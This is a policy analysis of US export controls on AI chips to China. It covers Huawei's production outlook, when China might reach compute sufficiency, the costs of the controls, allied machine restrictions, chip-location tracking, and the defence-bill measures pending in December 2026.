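The condition on machines and parts is the hardest to meet, because one missing machine can hold up a whole production line. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make the chip industry more than 70% self-sufficient by 2028. The industry could average 70%, or even 95%, without being self-sufficient in lithography. Chip design software is another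 gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that Huawei could base its phone operating system on open-source code but has to develop design software almost from scratch.

Huawei can also replace one foreign dependency with another. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reports Ren's view that the company's new approach to chip design is crucial to its survival because it allows progress without EUV. One part of that approach, LogicFolding, needs bonding machines, and Epoch AI identifies the Austrian company EV Group as a key supplier of them. Governments could still add those machines to the export controls. China's Naura unveiled its own bonder in March 2026, which might remove that risk for Huawei if it works well enough for large AI chips.

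If China met every condition except the one on machines and parts, refusing to sell it finished chips would achieve very little, but the controls on machines would still limit how fast it could add factories or move to denser chips.

### Why sufficiency can come before parity

A country has parity when it has as much compute as the leader. It can be far from parity and still have sufficiency, meaning enough compute for the tasks that matter, such as training a strong model, running it for the armed forces or serving the domestic economy.

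CSIS compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. It projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, but argued that China only had to concentrate enough of them in one laboratory. It estimated that China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips, and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 later. This argument doesn't depend on the total for China, which was probably too high because it included 1.9 million Huawei chips from 2024 and 2025, when Huawei seems to have made about a million.

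Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a similar measure in January 2025. He said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require "millions of chips", as quoted by 404 Media, and that the question was whether China could get them. On the estimates given earlier, mainland China will have roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, but dozens of companies will share them.

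The difference between sufficiency and parity is easiest to see in the growth rates. If the leader makes N units of compute a year and the follower makes C, and their output grows n-fold and c-fold a year, the follower reaches parity after

ln (N / C) / ln (c / n) years

If the leader's output grows at least as fast as the follower's, the follower never catches up. But the follower's output will eventually meet a fixed requirement at any positive growth rate.

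The table starts with 1.85 million Chinese-made H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and production of 1.1 million a year. It ignores chips that wear out. Five million H100-equivalents is about what OpenAI and Anthropic will each control at the end of 2026. For parity, the table assumes Nvidia's output reaches 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, as Epoch AI expects, and then grows by 25% a year.

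| Growth of Chinese output | Five million in total | Five million for one developer with a fifth of the chips | Yearly output equals Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2034 | Never |
| 50% | 2028 | 2032 | 2049 |
| 100% | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |

Even if its output doubles every year, China reaches parity five years after one of its developers has as much compute as Anthropic has now. Keeping up that growth until 2035 would be extraordinary, and if Nvidia's output also kept doubling, China wouldn't reach parity in any row of the table.

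Beijing's target is well short of parity. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. Chinese-made chips would reach that total in 2030 if output grew by 50% a year, and in 2031 if it grew by 25%. But official targets may be deliberately modest. CSIS suspects that China kept an earlier goal to 300 exaFLOPS partly to avoid provoking a stronger American response.

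Some compute requirements also rise over time. CSIS notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that a frontier model in 2030 might take millions. If so, China could have enough compute for everything AI can do today and still not have enough to compete at the frontier. Better algorithms, however, lower the requirements. A rival therefore has enough compute early on for established uses of AI, but may never have enough for a goal such as matching the best American model on the day of its release.

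### How the effect of a sale fades

As China makes more compute, a foreign sale of a given size matters less. Suppose the United States sells China chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, and ignore any displacement of Chinese production. In 2026 Huawei is likely to make 0.88 million H100-equivalents, so the sale multiplies that year's supply by

(0.88 + 3) / 0.88 ≈ 4.4

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, so the same sale adds only 17–25%. With the leader's effective compute growing 20-fold a year, the 4.4-fold increase is worth about six months of progress under the lag rule, and the 17–25% increase is worth less than a month.

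These figures compare the sale with one year's production. The same 3 million H100-equivalents would add about 86% to all the compute in mainland China at the end of 2026. How quickly the sale's effect fades also depends on Huawei's growth. If Huawei's output grew by only 50% a year, it would make about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and the sale would still add two-thirds to that year's production.

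The calculation changes if the chips on offer improve. Let F be the compute sold in the first year and D domestic output that year. If the same number of chips is sold every year, with the speed of each chip growing q-fold and domestic output g-fold, the sale multiplies supply after t years by

1 + (F / D) × (q / g)^t

The effect of a sale fades only if domestic output grows faster than the chips being sold improve. In the optimistic scenario, Huawei's output grows by 92–113% a year, so the chips would have to improve at that rate for the sale to keep its full effect. The table shows a sale of 3 million chips in 2030.

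| Yearly improvement since the H200 in 2026 | Compute sold in 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Addition to Huawei's output | Supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 17–25% | 1.2–1.3 |
| 25% | 7.3 | 41–61% | 1.4–1.6 |
| 50% | 15 | 84–127% | 1.8–2.3 |
| 72% | 27 | 147–221% | 2.5–3.2 |
| 100% | 48 | 267–400% | 3.7–5.0 |

The 72% row corresponds to a policy of selling technology that is four years old, as Washington does now with the H200, which uses a processor from 2022. Under that policy, it would offer Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip in 2030. Rubin has a 4-bit speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 140,000, nearly nine times that of an H100. Three million Rubins would more than double China's supply in 2030, even in the optimistic scenario for Huawei.

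So a growing domestic stack makes old foreign chips much less valuable to China but doesn't do the same for new ones. Controls on the best foreign chips could still have a large effect in 2030, even though selling H200s to China would hardly matter by then.

### When decisive AI arrives

Supporters and critics of the controls often disagree mainly about when AI will become powerful enough to change the balance between countries. If that happens before China's stack matures, the controls deprive China of compute when it matters most. If it happens later, the controls may have lost their effect by then and hastened Chinese self-sufficiency. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from a law and economics centre, calls this timeline the most important factor in choosing a policy.

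Amodei is the best-known supporter of the controls who expects decisive AI soon. In January 2025 he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in 2026 he wrote that it was likely if current trends lasted "only a year or two longer". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, tied the aim to China's progress instead of a date. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the American advantage depends on controlling chipmaking technology until China can make its own.

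This argument holds even if China can copy a model. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by ICLE, says training a model does almost nothing by itself. The economic and military gains come from running it on a large scale, which takes a lot of compute.

In ICLE's brief, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, represents the other view, which assumes that major advances take ten years or more. He thinks that denying China finished chips creates competitors to American companies, so he would drop those controls and tighten the ones on chipmaking machines. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, Ding argues,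 the benefits of the controls shrink and the risk of an independent Chinese chip industry matters more.

Some people fall between these positions. Patel expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI "does something in the short-term". Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, said on the same podcast that he would add a few years to the AI companies' predictions, which would make his own 2030 or slightly later.

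To see how much the date matters, suppose China makes 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia would sell it another 3 million a year without controls on finished chips. Suppose also that Chinese output grows more slowly if Nvidia is selling, and that the controls on chipmaking machines stay in place either way.

| Growth of Chinese output without sales | Growth with sales | Yearly supply is larger without sales from | Total supply since 2026 is larger without sales from |
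|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2029 | 2030 |
| 100% | 90% | 2030 | 2032 |
| 50% | 40% | 2032 | 2034 |

The controls leave China with less compute in every row if AI becomes decisive in 2028, but with more if it becomes decisive in 2036. Amodei and Ding could therefore agree on every number in the table and still want opposite policies if they expect AI to become decisive at different times.

The table probably makes the controls look worse than they are. It assumes Nvidia's sales would slow Chinese production for many years, although Beijing has so far limited imports to prevent that. It also keeps those sales fixed at 3 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia sold better chips each year, the dates in the last two columns would be later.

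Ding also points out that Amodei's predicted dates keep slipping. The latest predicted year moved from 2027 to 2028 between January 2025 and May 2026, a slip of about a year in 16 months. This warrants some caution, but the predicted date is still getting closer, and AI progress sped up in 2026.

The argument about slow adoption is stronger, though it doesn't apply equally to every use of AI. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies and armies can almost immediately start using a model that finds software flaws, but reorganising a supply chain or an air force around AI could take many years.

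A more basic objection is that no single moment will decide the competition. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises Washington for treating it as winner-takes-all, and Anthropic concedes that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a "finish line". If AI becomes important gradually, the value of the controls is the sum of what each year's lead is worth, so a few years of delay would have some value without deciding the outcome.

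Anthropic argues that an early lead can compound, because compute also speeds up the research behind the next models. Distillation and published methods weaken that effect, so an early year of delay probably matters more than a late one but doesn't decide the outcome.

### When forecasters expect self-sufficiency

Sceptics mostly compare Huawei with Nvidia. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis reaches a similar conclusion. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate in June that China's best chips were falling further behind, largely because of the controls.

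Optimists are more likely to compare Chinese supply with Chinese demand. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* expected domestic chips to rise from 17% of China's AI chip market in 2023 to 55% by 2027. Aigazine gives later Bernstein figures in which output exceeds demand in 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* says that China's memory makers are "one cycle, not one decade" behind and could catch up in 2028.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
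|---|---|---|
| Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | Substantial disadvantage until at least 2030 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Much smaller shortage of advanced wafers by 2035 |
| Futurum | 2026 | Chance to catch up in memory in 2028 |
| Bernstein | 2026 | AI chip output exceeds domestic demand in 2028 |
| Ren Zhengfei | February 2025 | Over 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028 |

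Bernstein also estimates that China has about 15% as much AI compute as the United States and could match it by 2035, according to AllMind. That is seven years after Bernstein expects domestic chips to cover demand.

The 2028 figures depend on Chinese output more than doubling in one year, from $39 billion in 2027 to $91 billion, while demand grows from $69 billion to $88 billion. If a chip as fast as the H100 costs $20,000 to $30,000, Bernstein's output figure for 2028 equals 3 to 4.5 million of them. That would still be less than 5% of Nvidia's expected output. Chinese supply could therefore match what Chinese companies plan to buy and still leave them with far less compute than American companies.

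Goldman Sachs is more cautious about the date. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) reports that the bank expects supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 46% a year and the shortage to narrow. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* gives the growth of demand as 17%. Over the ten years from 2025, the share of demand that domestic supply covers would therefore grow by a factor of

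(1.46 / 1.17)¹⁰ ≈ 9

If domestic supply still does not exceed demand in 2035, Goldman's figures imply that it covered at most 11% of demand in 2025 and will cover at most a third in 2030. Bernstein puts the 2025 share at 43%. The estimates can differ this much because Goldman counts wafers for all advanced chips, while Bernstein counts the value of AI chips, some of which contain foreign dies.

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario would require Huawei's compute to grow 14- to 20-fold from 2026 to 2030. At Goldman's growth rate of 46% a year, China's production of advanced wafers would grow about 4.5-fold over the same period. Huawei would therefore need three to four and a half times as much compute as in 2026 for every advanced wafer China makes, through better designs, higher yields or a larger share of the wafers.

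Both camps agree that memory is the main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, and Futurum also finds that memory limits production more than dies do. Evidence from the next two years should show which forecasts are closer.

| Observation | If the optimists are right | If the sceptics are right |
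|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chip output in 2028 | 3–4.5 million H100-equivalents | About 1–1.5 million |
| CXMT's best memory in volume production in 2027 | HBM4 | HBM3 or HBM3E |
| Ascend prices | Fall as supply overtakes demand | Stay high, with long waits |
| Chips for large training runs when Nvidia's are available | Increasingly Ascends | Still Nvidia's |
| Lithography in new SMIC lines | Chinese scanners in regular use | Almost entirely ASML's |

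Falling prices may be the earliest signal. In an earlier report, Bernstein expected the industry to go from a chip shortage to a surplus as early as 2027, which would push prices down. Cheap Nvidia imports could also force prices down, so this signal is most reliable while Beijing keeps most of those imports out.

New product announcements are less informative. *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that Huawei's Ascend 960DT could free China from the American restrictions, but the chip's total shipments in 2027 will be much better evidence of that than its launch.

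## What the controls cost and how they can be adjusted

Whether the controls are worth keeping also depends on their drawbacks. American companies lose sales in China, the Chinese government retaliates by withholding minerals, and allied governments object when the United States tries to decide what their companies may export.

### What American companies lose

The clearest losses come from sudden rule changes. After Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. It told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the next quarter. Lam Research, an American chip equipment maker, estimated that the October 2022 controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023.

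Nvidia's longer-run losses are harder to measure. It can't get as much memory as it wants, so memory that doesn't go into chips for China can go into chips for other customers. Nvidia then loses only the difference in profit between the two sales. If demand elsewhere fell below what Nvidia can make, losing the Chinese market would cost it much more.

American toolmakers have done surprisingly well in China. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that revenue at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). This is probably because Chinese factories bought machines before the next round of controls. The companies may bear much of the cost later, when these customers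 have stockpiled machines and can't buy the newest models.

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the controls cut American companies' market value by $130 billion. The affected companies also borrowed less from banks, made less profit and employed fewer people. But a fall in share prices reflects what investors fear at the time, and Nvidia alone has since gained many times $130 billion in market value.

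If lost sales had hurt innovation, the harm should appear in research budgets. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks and used executives' statements to investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

| Controls | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth in research spending, other companies |
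|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Huawei, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| AI chip and machine controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

Patent filings also rose faster at the affected companies after 2019, by 21% compared with 12%. Patent data for the later period weren't yet available.

The 2022 result probably reflects the AI boom more than the controls. The companies that lost Chinese sales made AI chips, or the machines for producing them, just as demand for both took off. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the study, offers this as one explanation and warns against reading the result as support for ever wider controls. The study is good evidence that research spending didn't collapse, but it can't show whether spending would have grown by 68% or 80% without the controls.

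In *Decoupling Risks*, a report for ITIF, Long (2025) argues that lost revenue must eventually reduce research. She models a hypothetical halt to all US chip trade with China, in which American companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. If they spent 18% of revenue on research, roughly the industry's usual share, that loss would cut research spending by about $14 billion a year. The actual controls leave most of that trade alone, so they should cost far less.

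In the model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion from the sales American companies lose, and companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion. American companies therefore have good reason to want allied governments to adopt the same restrictions.

### Retaliation with minerals

China has followed several rounds of controls with restrictions of its own. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the first two in the table.

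| Chinese step | What it restricted | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Purchases of Micron's memory chips for key infrastructure | The controls of October 2022 |
| July 2023 | Exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines |
| December 2024 | All exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | American controls on memory and more machines |
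| October 2025 | Foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths | An American rule extending restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies |

The December 2024 ban came one day after the American rules, though the order of events doesn't prove that every step was retaliation. In August 2023 Intel also had to abandon its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it.

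Rare earths are China's most powerful means of retaliation. They go into the magnets of electric motors and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, Beijing suspended its newest rare-earth rules for a year and Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries. Chip controls caused only part of this dispute, since Beijing had already introduced some rare-earth licences in April 2025 in response to tariffs.

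The threat of retaliation also discourages Washington from enforcing its rules. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A control loses much of its effect when officials are afraid to enforce it, though nobody can quantify that loss.

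### Why machine controls need the Netherlands and Japan

The United States can keep Nvidia's chips out of China with little help from other countries, but it doesn't make lithography machines. ASML makes the leading ones, and Japan's Nikon and Canon make others. Japan's Tokyo Electron also competes with American companies in etching and deposition. If Washington restricted only its own toolmakers, Chinese factories could buy many of the same kinds of machines from Japan.

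The first allied controls left gaps. In 2023 the Netherlands covered a small number of products, while Japan required licences for 23 types of technology. Neither named China as a country of concern or followed the United States in applying its rules to foreign companies. CSIS reports that Chinese chipmakers bought many Dutch and Japanese machines before the rules took full effect.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would pressure both governments. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced machines in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Washington has some power to do this because foreign machines contain American technology. ASML, for example, gets its light sources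 from a subsidiary in California.

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The Dutch parliament argued in a letter to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on restrictions through consultation.

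China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, though IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts the share at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth of China's toolmakers gives his claim some support.

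The Dutch government objects mainly to who decides the export rules. It has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it also restricted some older DUV models, so it may accept tighter rules that it negotiates itself.

Japan has similar commercial interests and is already under Chinese pressure. In September 2026, Beijing began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) links the deposits to a dispute over Taiwan rather than to chip controls. Still, Japan has reason to worry about what Beijing would do if Japan also tightened its controls on chipmaking machines.

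### A limit that moves with Huawei's chips

Before 2022, the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals and let them buy older technology, an approach that CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls a "sliding scale". In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, replaced this with the goal of "as large of a lead as possible".

A new version could tie the limit to China's own chips, letting American companies sell any chip no better than what Huawei makes in volume. The table compares total processing performance (TPP) with that of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026.

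| Chip or limit | TPP | Compared with the Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.3 |
| Licence threshold since 2022 | 4,800 | 0.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 2 |
| Limit for case-by-case review since January 2026 | 21,000 | 2.6 |
| Best Nvidia Blackwell | 56,000 | 7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 17.5 |

Current policy is looser than such a limit, because it allows H200s, which are twice as fast as the Ascend 950. If Huawei doubles performance with each generation as planned, the Ascend 960 will reach a TPP of about 16,000 in 2027, and the H200 would then fall within the limit. The Ascend 970 would reach about 32,000 in late 2028, still well below a Blackwell. The limit would rise with each Huawei generation, but it would fall further behind Nvidia's best chip for as long as Huawei's chips do.

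The rule would have to specify which Chinese chips count in setting the limit. The 910C is faster than the 950, but Huawei built it with foreign memory and probably with many dies from TSMC. If it counted, China could raise the limit with parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. Memory bandwidth would need a limit too, since TPP doesn't measure it.

The larger weakness is that a moving limit depends on China already having plenty of chips of the permitted quality. In that case, equivalent foreign chips would mostly replace domestic ones and take revenue from Huawei. But as long as Huawei can't meet demand, foreign chips mostly add to China's total supply.

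A quota could solve this. A cap of 10% of what China's own factories make would have let American companies sell it about 110,000 H200s in 2026. But setting the cap would require a reliable estimate of Chinese output, and the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production was too low by a factor of four.

A moving limit makes more sense as Chinese supply approaches demand, because the United States then gives up little by allowing sales and its companies earn some revenue. The limit serves no purpose if Beijing blocks the permitted chips anyway.

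### A limit that stays where it is

The opposite approach is to leave the threshold alone while chips improve, which tightens the controls without any new rule. The 4,800 threshold was 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip in 2022 and is 3.4% of Rubin's. From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's best TPP grew about 1.7-fold a year, so the threshold fell by about 42% a year as a share of that figure.

A performance threshold for chip exports works well if the rival can't make chips above it. Huawei already can, so the threshold no longer keeps that level of performance out of China. It still reduces the number of such chips China has, and will until domestic supply meets demand.

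Over time, a fixed limit also restricts a growing number of ordinary products. When the 2023 rules restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, some Chinese online shops tripled the price. CSIS describes the effects as "essentially consumer, not strategic". The limit also applies to each chip, not to the total bought, so Chinese companies can order millions of cards that fall just below it, as they reportedly did with the RTX Pro 5500.

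### Machines, spare parts and memory

Washington could also sell China more finished chips and concentrate its controls on what China needs to make its own. This approach suits someone who expects AI to become decisive in the 2030s rather than 2028, because denying China a chipmaking machine in 2027 reduces its chip output for many years.

The approach assumes that Chinese factories still depend on foreign suppliers. Even China's new immersion scanner contains foreign parts, so controls on components could slow its production too.

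Advance warning weakens these controls by giving China time to buy equipment before they take effect. If China bought a third of the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML deploys each year, in line with its share of ASML's 2025 revenue, it would get about 18 during the MATCH Act's 150-day warning period. That is nearly as many as the 20 that the Chinese maker Aishengna plans to build in all of 2027.

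Restricting spare parts and servicing would affect machines that China already has. If a tenth of its remaining immersion scanners went out of use each year for lack of parts, 59% would be left after five years. That rate is hypothetical, since nobody outside the factories knows how well their engineers could keep the machines running. The control would stop working once China could replace the machines it lost, which at this rate would take 20 new Chinese machines a year for a fleet of 200, provided they were as good as ASML's.

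Memory controls could stop working as early as 2028 if CXMT catches up as fast as Futurum thinks possible, but a ban on EUV machines will probably remain useful into the 2030s.

### Tracking chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, another bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One way to do this is to have a trusted server send the chip a coded question and time the reply:

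maximum distance = signal speed × response time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip in a permitted location look too distant, but a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster. He could try to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from another device, so the key needs good protection.

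Tracking is valuable while smuggled chips make up a large share of the rival's compute. If it had stopped 360,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of the smuggling assumed for 2026, it would have reduced the compute added in mainland China by 22%. The same amount would be only 2–3% of Huawei's output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.

Tracking can't recover chips that smugglers have already delivered. It also can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it is supposed to be. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring foreign data centres to identify their end users.

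### Trading relaxation for concessions

A government can also relax a control in return for something, as happened in the 2025 truce. The Trump administration has also taken money, first 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales and then a 25% tariff on the H200. A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026 would be $600 million, a small sum for a concession on national security.

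Relaxing a control is valuable to Beijing only if Chinese industry can't supply the same product. Beijing left most of the approved H200s outside the mainland, so offering more of them would probably win few concessions. Offering memory and lithography machines would win more, but it would also do more to strengthen China's domestic stack. Each item loses its bargaining value as that stack improves, which is an argument for trading early.

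Beijing can also take back its concession more easily than Washington can. Chips in a Chinese data centre will work for years even if the agreement ends, while Beijing can stop approving mineral exports at any time. Washington could reduce this risk by licensing chips in small batches for as long as the minerals keep coming.

Chatham House objects to using the controls as leverage in negotiations, partly because Washington's frequent changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It recommends adding other measures, such as limits on training compute, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users can ask. These measures could restrict access to American models but would do little about Chinese models running on Chinese chips unless Beijing agreed to similar limits.

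### The bills in Congress in December 2026

On 8 December, House Republicans released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes three chip measures and that the House could vote on it that week. None of the measures was law yet.

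| Bill | What it would do | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Gives Congress power over advanced chip exports and bans Blackwell sales to China for 18 months | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track their chips | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to match American machine controls | In the defence bill, in a softer form |
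| Michael Lawler's remote access bill | Extends export controls to rented compute | Passed by the House; the defence bill has its own provision |

The details of the Blackwell ban and the remote access provision come from McGuire, a former White House official. He told Reuters that the Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access, which would make a policy the administration adopted in November a legal requirement. He also said the softened MATCH Act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today.

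The measures have a good chance of passing because Congress has approved a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last senior lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Hours before the text came out, IO+ reported a Democratic senator's warning that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip into 2027. The Dutch trade minister had planned two days of talks in Washington that week to stop the act, so its wording could still change. Beijing had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

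Support for the bills grew after reports linked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang resigned in November and has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information.

The defence bill would leave H200 sales to case-by-case review. If it became law in December 2026, the Blackwell ban would last until about June 2028. Blackwell would then be four years old, about the age of the H200's processor when Washington approved that chip for China. Huawei's Ascend 960 should be on sale by then, but its planned performance would give it less than a third of the TPP of the best Blackwell.

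## Competition for the rest of the world

If China made enough AI chips for its own developers, refusing to sell it more would barely slow them. The United States and China would then compete mainly for customers in other countries. Most countries make no AI chips, so they must choose whose chips to buy, whose cloud to rent and whose models to run. This competition has already begun, because a government can run a useful AI system on a few thousand chips, and China can spare that many long before it catches up.

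### What a supplier gains

Revenue from abroad is the most obvious gain for China, but probably the least important. Malaysia plans to spend 2 billion ringgit (about $480 million) on its national AI project. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China's market for AI computing could reach 646 billion yuan (roughly $97 billion) by 2030. Huawei would need about 200 projects the size of Malaysia's to earn that much abroad.

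Foreign developers may be worth more to Huawei than foreign sales, because its software improves as users find faults in it. Huawei plans to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). People who learn to program Huawei's Ascend chips at work are likely to recommend them for the next project.

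Huawei is also trying to influence technical standards. iAfrica reports that in 2026 the company published a reference design for AI data centres in North Africa, with guidance on how to build them. A government that follows the design will find it easier to order Huawei's equipment.

Data access and political leverage depend on who operates the system. A foreign company that runs a country's cloud may be able to read the country's data, and the company's home government may order it to hand over some of that data or cut off the service. Many governments therefore want "sovereign AI", systems they control themselves, usually on their own territory.

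The White House gave other countries another reason to look beyond American technology in 2026, when it briefly barred foreigners from the most advanced American models. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Star's *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). Using this leverage has a drawback, because cutting off one customer makes the others look for alternatives.

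### How hard each layer is to leave

Open-weight models create the least lock-in for their users. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with its own copy of a model's parameters doesn't depend on the developer, because no company can take that copy away. The government can also switch to a better open model whenever one appears, though it would need to do some testing and retraining. The essay's argument about control is sound, but it also claims that open models have reached the frontier, while most measurements show them several months behind.

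Users of a Chinese open-weight model don't have to use Chinese chips. A Brazilian company can run DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre. Amazon and Nvidia earn money from this, while DeepSeek benefits only because Brazilian developers become somewhat more familiar with its model.

A government can use Chinese models without buying Huawei's Ascend chips, but one that buys the chips for its own system will probably run Chinese models on them. The best American models are closed, and their developers don't offer them on Ascends. The government can therefore run only open-weight models on its system, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

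The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Layer | What leaving it involves | Likely hold on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Testing and adapting another model | Weeks to months |
| AI chips | Buying new hardware and adapting software | Until the next purchase, perhaps 4 to 6 years |
| Cloud service | Moving data and rewriting programs that use the provider's own tools | Several years |
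| Government applications | Replacing databases, cameras and working methods together | Ten years or more |

Huawei is bidding to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that their software would recognise people and vehicles and check them against a national population database. Egypt could replace the system's chips fairly easily, but replacing the whole system would be much harder once police and ministries relied on it.

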